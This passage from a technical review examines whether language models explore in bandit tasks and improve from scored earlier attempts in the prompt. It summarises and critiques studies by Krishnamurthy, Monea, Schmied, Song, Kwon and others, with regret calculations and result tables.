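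Whether a model is prepared for a task that changes partway through depends on its training. DeepMind's agent trained on tasks that stayed fixed for as long as its memory lasted, as did the models of Lin and colleagues. The second Vintix model saw its training contexts in random order, with no information about position, so its training gave it no basis for weighting recent steps more heavily than old ones.

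Rentschler and Roberts did train their model for changes of map, using data in which the map changed every 20 to 40 episodes. In the test, they let the model play 30 episodes on one map, then changed the holes, the size of the map, the start and the goal without telling it. The average score over 50 runs fell and then recovered almost to its earlier level. Because the model had practised both this kind of change and its timing, it may have learned to discount old episodes on Frozen Lake without gaining any general ability to detect when earlier evidence no longer applies. The test also included only one change, so it did not show whether the model could use the old episodes again if the first map returned.

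## Whether language models explore when rewards arrive in the prompt

In the two-step task of Demircan and colleagues, much of the exploration came from random choices in the early episodes rather than from Llama. From 2024 on, other groups tested whether ordinary language models explore when they make every choice themselves.

### Regret and the less-tried arm

Most of these tests use bandits. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) lists generalising, exploring and planning as three abilities that a decision-making agent needs. A bandit tests almost only exploration. Every pull presents the same situation, so the agent doesn't need to generalise, and no pull changes the arms' later rewards, so it doesn't need to plan. The agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulled, so it must pull the other arms to learn about them.

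Regret measures what the wrong pulls cost. If the best arm has an average reward of $\mu^\star$, arm $a$ has an average of $\mu_a$, and the agent pulls it $N_a(T)$ times in $T$ pulls, then

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_a (\mu^\star - \mu_a)\,\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)].$$

The main test of Krishnamurthy and colleagues had five arms. The best arm won with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, so each pull of a worse arm adds 0.2 to the regret. Choosing at random gives a regret of 16 over 100 pulls. A good algorithm's regret grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of pulls, so its average regret per pull shrinks towards zero. An agent that permanently stops choosing the best arm adds 0.2 to its regret with every further pull.

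Upper-confidence-bound rules such as UCB1 guard against this by giving less-tried arms a larger bonus, so those arms get tried again. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a simplified version in which an arm pulled $n$ times gets a bonus of $\sqrt{1/n}$.

A greedy chooser, which always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far, can permanently stop pulling the best arm. Suppose it starts by pulling each of the five arms once. The best arm gives no reward with probability 0.4, and at least one of the others gives one with probability $1 - 0.6^4 = 0.87$. Both happen in about 35% of runs. The best arm's average then stays at 0 while another arm's average stays above 0, so the greedy chooser never pulls the best arm again. In some other runs, it abandons the best arm a little later. In simulations, the greedy baseline never pulled the best arm in the second half of 100 pulls in 48% of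 runs, compared with 2% for the upper-confidence-bound rule.

### The arm that GPT-4 stopped trying

Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a description of the bandit and a record of their earlier pulls. They built the prompts from five two-way choices:

- The story was about pressing buttons or about showing advertisements.
- The wording was neutral or hinted at the need to explore.
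- The history listed every pull or gave only each arm's count and average.
- The model named one arm or gave a probability for each.
- The model answered at once or reasoned first.

This makes 32 prompts. GPT-4 was expensive to run, so the main test tried it on ten representative set-ups, with ten runs of 100 pulls each.

At that scale, total reward is a poor measure of exploration. The median run of the upper-confidence-bound rule finished only about three rewards ahead of the median greedy run, and luck alone shifts a run's total by about five. The researchers therefore counted suffix failures, runs in which the model never pulled the best arm after some early point. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pulled the best arm in the second half of 5 out of 10 runs, even though its median reward was higher than the upper-confidence-bound rule's. When they extended the runs to 500 pulls, more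 than 60% failed in this way, and GPT-4's reward fell well behind the rule's.

Asking GPT-4 for probabilities produced the opposite failure. It kept spreading its pulls almost evenly and never settled on the better arms.

The only set-up that avoided both failures combined GPT-4 with the button story, the hint to explore, the summarised history, a repeated instruction to reason first, and a temperature of 0, which makes the model always give its most probable output. In 40 longer runs of 200 pulls each, 3% had suffix failures, compared with 12% when the full list of pulls replaced the summary. Even the successful set-up had a lower median reward than the upper-confidence-bound rule, so "explored well" here means that it kept trying the best arm.

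GPT-4 could evidently explore once an outside program did the counting for it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite a similar result by Park and colleagues, whose prompt reweighted each past result by the probability of the choice that led to it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did well on the same five-armed bandit with this prompt, but failed without the reweighting. A program can easily supply counts and averages for five buttons, but these are much less useful in a task where the model may never meet the same situation twice.

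### Classification as a bandit

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tested that harder case by turning classification into a contextual bandit, where the reward depends on both the action and the situation. In one task, Banking77, the model names the intent behind a bank customer's question, then receives feedback in words on whether it was right. The prompt never lists the 77 possible intents, and after a mistake the model does not see the correct one.

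The plain method puts every past question and answer in the context, along with whether the answer was correct. Over 10,000 questions from Banking77, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on held-out questions fell from 17.2% to 10.4%, while that of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 6.4% to 17.4%. On a task with 50 question types, Qwen fell from 14.6% to 1.4%. When the context kept only correct answers and the models sampled at a high temperature, Llama reached 64.8% on Banking77 and Qwen reached 57.2%. Changing the temperature did not fix the plain method, so the wrong answers in the context were holding it back.

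There are two likely reasons. First, a verdict of "wrong" rules out only one of the 77 intents, while "right" gives the answer. Second, a model that starts at 17% accuracy adds about five mistakes to its context for every correct answer, and if it tends to continue the patterns in its context, it will make more of the same mistakes. In a run without verdicts, the plain method ended at 3.4%, as one would expect from a model copying its own errors.

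Monea and colleagues also tried randomising the context. For each new question, they included each stored correct answer with probability 0.1. After 1,000 correct answers, the context holds about 100 of them, and the selection changes with each question. Language models are sensitive to which examples they see, so changing the context varies their guesses without a high temperature. On Banking77, Llama reached 66.0% this way and Qwen 72.2%, and accuracy had fewer sudden dips than with the previous method. With as many correctly labelled examples as fitted in the context, the two models scored 84.6% and 86.2%.

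The exploration here comes from the program's random draws. The experiments with altered feedback show how much of the learning comes from the model's own reading of the rewards. These are the final accuracies of Llama with randomised contexts on Banking77 and on CLINC150, a similar task with 150 intents:

| Earlier answers in the context | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 17.2% | 24.6% |
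| Correct answers only | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| All answers, true verdicts | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| All answers, 10% of verdicts reversed | 39.4% | 58.6% |
| All answers, no verdicts | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All answers, all verdicts reversed | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Wrong answers only | 21.4% | 20.8% |

Without rewards, Llama still gained 14 points on each task, nearly half of what it gained when it saw all its answers with true verdicts. Monea and colleagues call the gains without rewards negligible, but they are too large for that. Seeing questions from the right field with some plausible labels apparently helps even when the labels aren't marked as right or wrong. Reversing the verdicts should push a model that follows rewards back to its starting accuracy or below it, but Llama still gained 11 points on one task and 20 on the other.

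True verdicts added 15 and 19 points over no verdicts, which is the best estimate of how much the model itself gained from using the rewards. Deleting the wrong answers added another 20 and 23 points, but here a program used the rewards, and the model only had to imitate the answers that remained. Monea and colleagues similarly credit the strong results to exploration, filtering and ordinary learning from examples.

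Improvement depends more clearly on the rewards in a version with meaningless labels, such as "label" followed by a number. Llama rose from 2.0% to 45.4% on Banking77 when it kept its correct answers. The researchers saw no improvement without rewards, since unmarked guesses at meaningless labels give the model nothing useful to imitate.

Monea and colleagues claimed in-context reinforcement learning in general in an early version of their paper, then narrowed the claim to bandits in the revised title. Each episode in their experiments is a single answer, marked right or wrong. The models also had to answer immediately, and the researchers think the models might learn from mistakes if they could reason about them first.

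### Greed, copying and the unused calculation

The one successful prompt for GPT-4 suggested that arithmetic might be the obstacle. *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) removed most of the arithmetic by giving the model each arm's average reward and bonus, so it only had to add the two and pick the arm with the largest sum. A system's win rate was the share of its comparisons with other systems in which it earned significantly more. Over 16 bandits, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a win rate of 45.5% with the full list of pulls, 60.0% with counts and averages, and 59.6% with averages and bonuses. Always picking the arm with the largest sum had a win rate of 90.6%. Supplying the numbers helped far more in a film recommendation task, where Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rate rose from 7.1% to 64.3%.

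By a second measure, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash learned little as its record grew. With counts and averages in the prompt, it chose the best arm in 9.3% of its first 100 pulls and 10.7% of its first 1,000. The corresponding figures for the upper-confidence-bound rule were 32.7% and 65.0%.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes of poor exploration in Google's open Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. On bandits with 10 arms and 50 pulls, the smallest model tried 4 arms on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. The models tried nearly all of these arms in the first ten pulls, then stuck with the best one they had seen. When they could not reason before answering, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms.

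To test for copying, the researchers wrote records of random play that ended with the last action repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model then chose the repeated arm 96% of the time, however poor its reward. The largest did so only 14% of the time, but it was greedy instead. Copying would explain some of the failures of Monea and colleagues' plain method. Copying also appeared in a variant of their randomised method that used less computation by keeping eight contexts and extending them over time. One context filled up with a single label, the small model Phi-3.5-mini began to answer only with that label, and this pattern spread to the other contexts.

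Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest Gemma to write out the upper-confidence-bound rule, calculate each arm's total and act on the result. It identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. After a correct calculation, however, it chose the greedy arm 58% of the time and the arm it had identified only 21% of the time. They call this the knowing-doing gap. They define the greedy arm as the one with the highest total among the arms already tried, so whenever the model chose it over the arm it had identified, the identified arm was one it had never pulled.

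The simplest remedy, a program that made the model try every arm once at the start, was also the most effective. With it, the largest Gemma came close to the performance of the upper-confidence-bound rule. So the model could use rewards once it had them, but it didn't explore enough on its own to get them. Trying each arm once won't be enough on every bandit problem, though. The greedy baseline of Krishnamurthy and colleagues also started by trying each arm once, and it still abandoned the best arm in about half its runs.

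### Training a model to explore

Both groups also changed the weights. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict the next choice in recorded runs of the upper-confidence-bound rule, which is algorithm distillation applied to a language model. Flash's win rate rose from 27.7% to 65.6%, above that of the larger Pro model. Training on easy bandits with 5 arms also raised the win rate on hard ones with 20 arms, from 34.0% to 48.4%.

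Schmied and colleagues instead trained Gemma with reinforcement learning on its own reasoning and choices. As in RL², each choice got credit for later rewards in the run, so exploring could be reinforced even if it brought no immediate reward. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried about half of the 10 arms, up from 40%. It also copied frequent actions less, though it still did so when the record repeated an action many times. When they added a reward of 1 during training each time the model tried a new arm, it tried about 70% of them. With 512 tokens for reasoning instead of 256, it matched the trained 9-billion-parameter model.

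None of this worked as well as training the model to imitate a good algorithm. After fine-tuning on 32,000 recorded runs of the upper-confidence-bound rule, the same small model had about as little regret as the rule itself. Duan and colleagues had seen the same pattern with their recurrent network on 50 arms. But imitation requires a good algorithm to record, and there isn't one for most tasks that people give to language models. Lin and colleagues avoid this requirement by training the model with rewards for success across several episodes.

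### Newer models and the names of the arms

Some newer models did much better on a simple bandit, as long as the arms had meaningless names. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite three arms with rewards of 75, 50 and 25. It scaled regret from 0 for always choosing the best arm to 1 for always choosing the worst, so random choice scores 0.5. When the arms had random strings for names, Gemini scored 0.15, Qwen 0.16 and OLMo 0.29, compared with 0.15 for UCB1. When the same problem was about choosing fields to farm or clothes to recommend, OLMo scored 0.47, hardly better than random.

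The researchers then named the arms "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". When the names were accurate, Qwen got a perfect score (a regret of 0.00) without exploring or needing to learn from the rewards. When they swapped the names of the best and worst arms, regret rose to 0.79 for both Qwen and OLMo and to 0.27 for Gemini. In the clothing version, OLMo's regret was 1.00, which means it recommended the worst item almost every time. The rewards had no noise in these runs, so trying each item once would have revealed the best one.

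Early commitment to one arm therefore persists in some 2026 models, and a suggestive name is enough to trigger it. The good scores with meaningless names are weaker evidence that the older failures have gone. Three arms without noise are much easier than five arms that win 60% or 40% of the time. The prompt also supplied each arm's average again, so Qwen and Gemini did not have to work it out from a long, noisy record, which is where GPT-4 had failed. Austin and colleagues measured regret and the number of arms tried, which can't show whether a model acts on what it calculates. The models tested are also mid-sized or lightweight, so the strongest systems of 2026 may not share their failures.

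The same experiments showed that the sign of a reward affects these models' choices. Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, making the rewards −25, −50 and −75. UCB1 would make the same choices as before, because all the totals drop by the same amount, but the language models explored much more and were less influenced by misleading names. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models interpret a reward relative to the scale typical of their training text, where a negative score usually means that something has gone wrong.

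*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* had reported a related bias in 2024, in which models partly learn how a reward compares with the alternatives available at the time. Suppose option X gave a reward of 6 when the alternative gave 9, and option Y gave 4 when the alternative gave 2. A model with this bias may later prefer Y to X, although X gives the larger reward. In earlier work that the paper cites, the bias almost disappeared when the prompt included an instruction to estimate each option's reward before choosing.

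## Scored attempts in the prompt: the gains and whether the reward causes them

A bandit offers a few fixed choices, but most requests to a language model are more open and may call for a calculation, a program or a page of prose. In *Reward Is Enough* (ICLR 2026), Song and colleagues tested whether models also improve on open tasks when the prompt contains their own earlier answers with scores. They reported large gains and concluded that reinforcement learning emerges in ordinary language models with frozen weights. Kwon and colleagues also found gains from showing a model its earlier attempts, but most of the gain remained when the scores were false or missing.

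### A loop around a frozen model

In each round, a program builds a prompt from the task description, the model's earlier answers with their rewards, and a short instruction. The model writes a new answer, a scorer rates it, and the program saves the answer and its reward for later prompts. Unlike Monea and colleagues' program, this one does not select the good answers. The only feedback on each answer is a number after the word "Reward".

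Song and colleagues instructed the model either to explore, by giving an answer completely different from all the earlier ones, or to exploit, by using the earlier attempts to get a higher reward. The two instructions alternate in one version of the method, and in the other the model chooses between them in every round.

Their main example is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic, using each number once, to make 24. GPT-4.1 plays the game and, with a different prompt, also supplies the rewards. After each step it judges whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, and gives 3 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible". In one attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model computed 9 + 10 = 19 (reward 3), then 19 − 13 = 6 (reward 3), then 6 + 4 = 10 (reward 0). The reward of 0 marks the last step as the mistake, and the model can win by keeping the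 first two steps and multiplying 6 by 4.

So the rewards can add information even though they come from the same model as the answers. They also add computation. GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the problems with a brief step-by-step answer and 47% when it reasoned at length before answering. Scoring every step lets the model do more reasoning about the same numbers, and some of the gain from rewards may come from this extra reasoning.

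### The gains

Song and colleagues ran 50 rounds on each of 100 Game of 24 problems. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of them with alternating instructions and 84% when it chose for itself. Taking the best of 50 independent answers solved 49%. Self-Refine and Reflexion, which use feedback in words, solved 47% and 44%. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer and then revises it. In Reflexion, it writes notes on what went wrong and reads them before the next attempt.

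These figures are running maxima, so a problem counts as solved if an exact checker finds a correct answer in any of the 50 attempts. A user without such a checker would still have to identify the correct answer. However, the average success rate of the current attempt was also highest with alternating instructions, and it rose and fell as the model switched between exploring and exploiting.

Fifty independent attempts per problem solved only 49% of the problems. If every problem had the same 6% chance of success per attempt, they would have solved 95%, so GPT-4.1 must have kept failing in similar ways on about half the problems. Any method that pushes the model towards different answers could raise the result a lot, with or without useful rewards.

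Creative writing gives a better comparison because it does not rely on the running maximum. The model had to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending with a prescribed and usually odd sentence. GPT-4.1 scored each passage from 1 to 10 for coherence against a fixed reference text. Song and colleagues then had a separate automatic judge compare the passage from the 50th round, whatever its score, with the other methods' passages. The 50th-round passage won 94% of comparisons with the best-scored of 50 independent passages, 86% with Self-Refine, 78% with a single answer after long reasoning and 59% with Reflexion. Over another 50 rounds the coherence score kept rising, while Self-Refine's levelled off and then fell. But language models both assigned the rewards and judged the final comparisons, and a high score from such a judge does not necessarily mean that readers would prefer the text.

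On ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini's best return so far averaged 88 out of 100 with alternating instructions, compared with 83 for Self-Refine, 75 for independent attempts and 74 for Reflexion. Here the record also contains the game's reply to each action, such as a message that it does not recognise a command, so a model can learn from these replies without using the rewards.

The loop costs more per round than independent sampling because every prompt repeats all the earlier attempts, which independent sampling leaves out. By the 50th round, the model has read earlier attempts 1,225 times in total. The researchers therefore also compared the methods on ScienceWorld at equal dollar cost, and the loop still performed better.

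They tried four model set-ups on two mathematics competitions for high school students, HMMT and AIME. A trained reward model scored the answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | Competition | Single answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Scored attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 9.1 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 22.5 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
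| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | HMMT | 52.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | AIME | 66.6 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | HMMT | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | AIME | 17.6 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
| Phi-4 | HMMT | 5.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4 | AIME | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Scored attempts led in four rows, tied for the lead in three and lost in one. Most of these percentages are multiples of 3.3, which suggests 30 problems, so with Qwen, the lead of scored attempts over Self-Refine on AIME and their loss in reasoning mode each amount to about one problem. Self-Refine also narrowly beat scored attempts in creative writing with Phi-4, winning 52% of the comparisons. *Reward Is Enough* claims that its method outperforms both baselines in all settings, but its own results contradict this. The gains over a single answer are still large in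 every row, but Self-Refine and Reflexion share them to varying degrees without showing the model a list of scored answers.

### What the ablations separate

Song and colleagues call their argument a duck test, meaning that if the loop behaves like reinforcement learning in every way they can check, it probably is. They check whether rewards rise, whether the model balances exploring with exploiting, whether it improves as the context grows, and whether it does worse with a short context or without rewards.

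A model that only imitated its earlier answers would also pass most of these checks. The short context held only the last three attempts, and a model that reuses good pieces of its earlier answers would do better with 50 to draw on. The balance between exploring and exploiting comes at least partly from the instructions. Of these checks, only the one without rewards could help show whether the reward causes the gains.

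In that check, the researchers set every reward to zero, and the best score so far rose less. But a zero is still a reward, and in the Game of 24 it means that the remaining numbers cannot make 24, so it falsely marks a correct step as a failure. The instruction to get a higher reward than before then steers the model away from steps it should keep. The smaller gain is evidence that the rewards affect what the model writes, but measuring how much true rewards help would require deleting the rewards instead of falsifying them.

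The running maximum complicates the comparison further, because varied answers raise it. If a method gives the same answer to a problem every time and is right on 30% of problems, its running maximum stays at 30%, while 50 independent attempts with a 10% chance each would solve nearly every problem. A change in the rewards that made the model's answers less varied could therefore lower the running maximum even if the average answer stayed as good.

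Another ablation removed the rewards and always asked for a different answer. Its best score so far was clearly lower than the full method's. Song and colleagues take this as proof that the loop does more than try many answers and keep the best, which seems right. But the ablation also removed the instruction to improve on earlier attempts, which could explain some or all of the difference.

### Abstracts the model has never seen

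In another test, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles alone. The papers appeared after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. The reward was ROUGE recall, the share of the real abstract's wording that appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent drafts reached 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. With scored attempts in the prompt, the model reached 0.59 after 200 rounds and was still improving. If the measure counts single words, a score of 0.44 on a 150-word abstract means 66 matching words, and 0.59 means about 88.

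Repeated sampling does not easily explain this, since over a thousand samples did not come close. Learning from the rewards would explain it well. When the model adds a phrase to a draft and the score goes up, the hidden text probably contains that phrase or something like it. The score is the only part of the prompt that shows how close a draft is to the hidden text.

But recall does not penalize extra words, so a model could raise its score by writing longer abstracts that cover more of the field's vocabulary. A context full of earlier drafts might encourage this regardless of their scores. The reported comparison does not include a version with random or missing rewards, or one that fixes the length of the drafts. With those controls, this would be the strongest evidence in the paper.

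### Attention heads that follow the reward

Song and colleagues also examined the attention heads of Qwen3-32B during the writing task. They took five earlier attempts for each of 100 questions and gave each attempt a random reward of 1 or 10. They also made a comparison prompt in which every reward was 1. For each head in the last 32 layers, they measured attention to the words of each attempt and subtracted the attention to those words in the comparison prompt. Because the rewards were random, a head that merely attended more to better writing would not appear to follow the reward.

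The difference in attention correlated significantly with the reward in 597 of the 2,048 heads, or 29%. Chance alone would produce about 102. Among the 597 heads, 249 paid more attention to high-reward attempts and 348 to low-reward ones. The researchers compare this to a reinforcement learner that learns from both success and failure.

The heads are good evidence that the model registers the rewards, but the effect in any one of them may be tiny. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of 0.09 is statistically significant, yet it accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Changing "1" to "10" next to any other word might also shift attention in many heads, and the researchers did not test this with a meaningless label. Demircan and colleagues switched off their TD feature in Llama, but no such test was done on these heads, so it is unknown whether they contribute to the improvement.

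### The same loop with false rewards

Kwon and colleagues agree that models register the rewards, but they asked how much of the improvement depends on those rewards. In their main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B retried 40 tasks each from HumanEval+, MBPP+ and ScienceWorld. The first two benchmarks consist of short Python problems, where the reward is the share of unit tests the program passes. The model had 50 rounds for the Python problems and 10 for ScienceWorld, and its prompt held up to 10 earlier attempts.

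With true rewards, the model clearly did better than it did without earlier attempts in the prompt. Reversing the rewards made it slightly worse on the Python problems, but it still did much better than without earlier attempts, and its results were closer to those with true rewards. Random or missing rewards gave nearly the same curves as true ones. Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly on ScienceWorld. We would expect this pattern from imitation but not from reinforcement learning.

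The differences in the final round, with 95% confidence intervals, are as follows. ScienceWorld's are in points of return and the others in percentage points of the pass rate:

| Benchmark | True minus random rewards | True minus no rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | −0.8 (−9.4 to 7.9) | +2.0 (−6.7 to 10.6) |
| MBPP+ | +2.8 (−4.2 to 9.8) | +1.4 (−6.4 to 9.1) |
| HumanEval+ | +0.5 (−6.4 to 7.5) | +3.7 (−5.6 to 13.0) |

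None of the differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide. They are consistent with true rewards raising scores on ScienceWorld by as much as 10 points, twice the lead Song and colleagues reported there over Self-Refine. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved that the effect is zero.

In one follow-up on ScienceWorld, the researchers replaced the numeric rewards with words ranging from "failure" to "success". Reversing the words hurt the model's performance much more than reversing the numbers had. They suggest that models read rewards better as words. A model may therefore use a reward in one format but not another, so tests with only numeric rewards may underestimate how well it can use feedback.

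### The 14 pairs in 360

In the version with the same five attempts in every prompt, Kwon and colleagues tested six models on 30 problems from each Python benchmark, for a total of 360 problem-model pairs. Three of the models were open, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and three were commercial (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite).

The attempts with true rewards improved on an empty context in 147 of the 360 pairs. The researchers called one of these pairs reward-sensitive if the model also scored higher with true rewards than with either random or reversed ones. Only 14 pairs qualified, and no model had more than two on either benchmark. The stronger commercial models improved far more often than the small open ones, with GPT-5 mini improving on 23 of 30 HumanEval+ problems. Their improvements were no more sensitive to the reward, however.

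The count of 14 is not strong evidence that rewards do not matter, because it is lower than chance alone would produce without ties. If rewards made no difference and no two conditions ever had exactly the same score, each of the three conditions would be equally likely to score highest. True rewards would then win by luck in at least a third of the 147 improved pairs, or 49, and somewhat more because these pairs were selected for a good score with true rewards. A count of 14 suggests that many pairs ended in ties, which the definition counts against the reward.

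Ties are likely on short Python problems. If the earlier attempts help the model pass all the tests under every condition, the pair counts as insensitive to the reward, even though the reward could not have improved the result. The same problem arises if all five attempts in the prompt have the same pass rate, since true rewards then give the model no reason to prefer one to another. Counting only problems with mixed rewards and room for improvement would be more informative.

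In the accumulating version, about half the improved tasks on MBPP+ were reward-sensitive by the same definition, though Kwon and colleagues stress that the other half were not. Chance alone would make a third or more of the improved tasks appear reward-sensitive, so this result doesn't establish much of an effect. But it suggests that the 14 in 360 result was due to the particular set-up.

### What the model repeats

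The prediction about single attempts can detect smaller effects. Kwon and colleagues showed Qwen-3.5-9B ten attempts at a Python problem and measured how much more likely an attempt $\tau$ became when it was in the context $C$ than when only the other nine were:

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid C) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid C \setminus \{\tau\}),$$

averaged over the tokens of the attempt. Without any rewards, $\Delta$ was 0.416 for the worst attempt and 0.162 for the best. A value of 0.416 means that each token became about 1.5 times as likely. So showing the model a failed program makes it more inclined to write that program again.

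True rewards moved both values in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts. The worst attempt's value fell from 0.416 without rewards to 0.360, and the best attempt's rose to 0.173. Reversing only the reward of the attempt in question moved the values the other way, to 0.474 and 0.145. The largest shift from the values without rewards was 0.058, or 14% of 0.416. The researchers take this percentage as the size of the reward's effect relative to the effect of showing the attempt.

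A different comparison gives a larger figure. Replacing the worst attempt's true low reward with a false high one changes that attempt's value by 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing it. Imitation still has the stronger effect by this measure, but the reward's effect is not negligible.

The researchers also sampled 500 programs in each condition and counted how often the model reproduced an attempt exactly, apart from trivial differences such as formatting:

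| Content of the prompt | Worst attempt repeated | Best attempt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Same, with this attempt's reward reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, this attempt placed first | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| True rewards, this attempt placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| True rewards, brief reasoning before the program | 1.3% | 5.7% |

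For the best attempt, by contrast, the reward has the larger effect. Showing the attempt raises its rate by 0.7 percentage points, and adding its true reward raises the rate by another 1.2. These differences are too small to rely on, since a rate of 3% from 500 samples has a standard error of about 0.8 points. A fuller table in the appendix gives slightly different values for some conditions, including 14.9% instead of 13.2%.

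The effect of position is much larger than such errors. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt more than quadruples the rate at which the model repeats it, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that position matters several times more than reward. But the same move hardly raises the rate for the worst attempt, whereas a model that simply copied whatever came last would repeat both more often. The model must therefore favour the best attempt either because of its high reward or because the model itself judges the program to be good. Adding five extra copies of an attempt also raises the rate much more for the best attempt, to 22.8%, than for the worst, to 3.5%.

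To separate the effect of the reward from that of the model's own judgement, the researchers would have to put the best attempt last and reverse or delete its reward. If the rate stayed near 13%, the model would be recognising good programs without relying on the reward.

With true rewards and an immediate answer, the model repeated the best attempt only slightly more often than the worst. When it wrote a short thought first, it repeated the best attempt about four times as often as the worst. This fits Monea and colleagues' suggestion that models might learn from their mistakes if they could reason about them before answering, though here too the model may have judged the programs without using the rewards.

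Failure labels and instructions did little to stop the model from repeating earlier attempts. With true rewards, 30.5% of its programs matched one of the ten attempts in the prompt, compared with 16.3% when it saw only the problem. Setting all the rewards to zero lowered the rate to about 27%, and telling the model to try a meaningfully different direction left it at 30%. When Reflexion's notes replaced the attempts, the rate fell to about 12%. A long list of failed attempts may therefore hold a small model back even when each one is labeled as a failure, whereas notes on what went wrong give it no program to copy.

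### Damaged attempts that work as well

If the reward contributes so little, the improvement must come from the attempts themselves. Kwon and colleagues altered the attempts to see which of their properties matter. With intact attempts from earlier rounds, the average pass rate on MBPP+ was 0.245. It was 0.243 when the lines of each program were shuffled, 0.251 when lines from two programs alternated, and 0.242 when a stray token made the program invalid. It fell to 0.122 with attempts at a different problem and to 0.102 with random code tokens.

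So the attempts have to be for the right problem, but they don't have to be correct or even run. They may supply the expected format, the function name and the general approach, all of which a shuffled program still contains. The model evidently doesn't copy a broken program line by line, because a copy would fail the tests.

The intact attempts from earlier rounds were also no better than ten independent samples, which gave 0.250. In reinforcement learning, later attempts should be more useful than independent ones because rewards have guided the agent towards better answers, but here the loop added nothing beyond its first few samples.

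The same experiment on ScienceWorld is less convincing. Shuffled attempts gave an average return of −38.6 and intact ones −42.2, but attempts at a different task gave −43.0. Intact attempts were hardly more useful than irrelevant ones, so the fact that shuffled attempts worked equally well is weak evidence about what a useful attempt must contain. The low returns also suggest that the 9-billion-parameter model often ended an episode with a disastrous action, which carries a 100-point penalty. In *Reward Is Enough*, GPT-4.1 mini scored 69 with no earlier attempts to learn from. The two groups may have chosen different tasks and counted failures differently, but the weaker model may still have been too far from success for the rewards to guide it.

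### Random and reversed labels

Kwon and colleagues compare their results with findings on ordinary in-context learning, in which the prompt contains examples with answers, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. Min, Lyu and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that replacing the labels with random ones barely lowered performance. The examples helped by showing the model what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and what format to use. On this view, a reward in the prompt is another label, which a model can ignore while learning from the rest of the prompt.

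The comparison also suggests that the conclusion may not hold for larger models. Jerry Wei and colleagues reported in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) that large models can follow reversed labels, while small ones mostly keep to the labels' usual meaning. If rewards work like labels, larger models may follow rewards that smaller ones ignore. Kwon and colleagues note as a limitation that they did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters.

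The result for labels also depends on what the model can already do. It can judge a film review without labels and needs them only to learn the format. When Monea and colleagues used meaningless labels, their models improved only if they were given the rewards. Similarly, a model that can tell a good program from a bad one gains little from a pass rate, but it needs a score to determine how many words of an unseen abstract it has guessed correctly.

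### How both results could be true

The two groups used the same basic loop, but their rewards gave the model different amounts of information. In the Game of 24, Song and colleagues rewarded every step. A Python program received one score for the whole attempt, which can show that something is wrong but not where.

They also kept as many attempts in the prompt as would fit, up to 200 rounds' worth for the abstracts. Kwon and colleagues included at most ten, chosen at random from the record. By the 50th round, a single successful attempt among the 49 in the record had only a 20% chance of appearing in the prompt. When they instead chose the attempts with the highest rewards, the model did better than with the lowest-reward attempts, but hardly better than with random ones. A program that selects attempts by reward uses the rewards for the model, as in the experiments of Monea and colleagues.

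The instructions also differed. Half of the rounds in the alternating version asked the model to seek a higher reward, while the standard prompt in Kwon and colleagues' Python experiments described the numbers as success rates and asked only for the code. But the lack of an instruction can't explain everything, because their ScienceWorld prompt told the model to use the returns and the results with numerical rewards were still the same.

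These differences show that the experiments with false rewards took place under conditions where rewards could help less, but not that the large gains in *Reward Is Enough* come from the rewards. For small models with brief numerical feedback on whole attempts, the evidence favours imitation as the explanation. For larger models with detailed rewards and long records, the abstracts and the step-by-step scores make a real effect of reward plausible, but the controls that could confirm it are missing.

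### An experiment to decide between them

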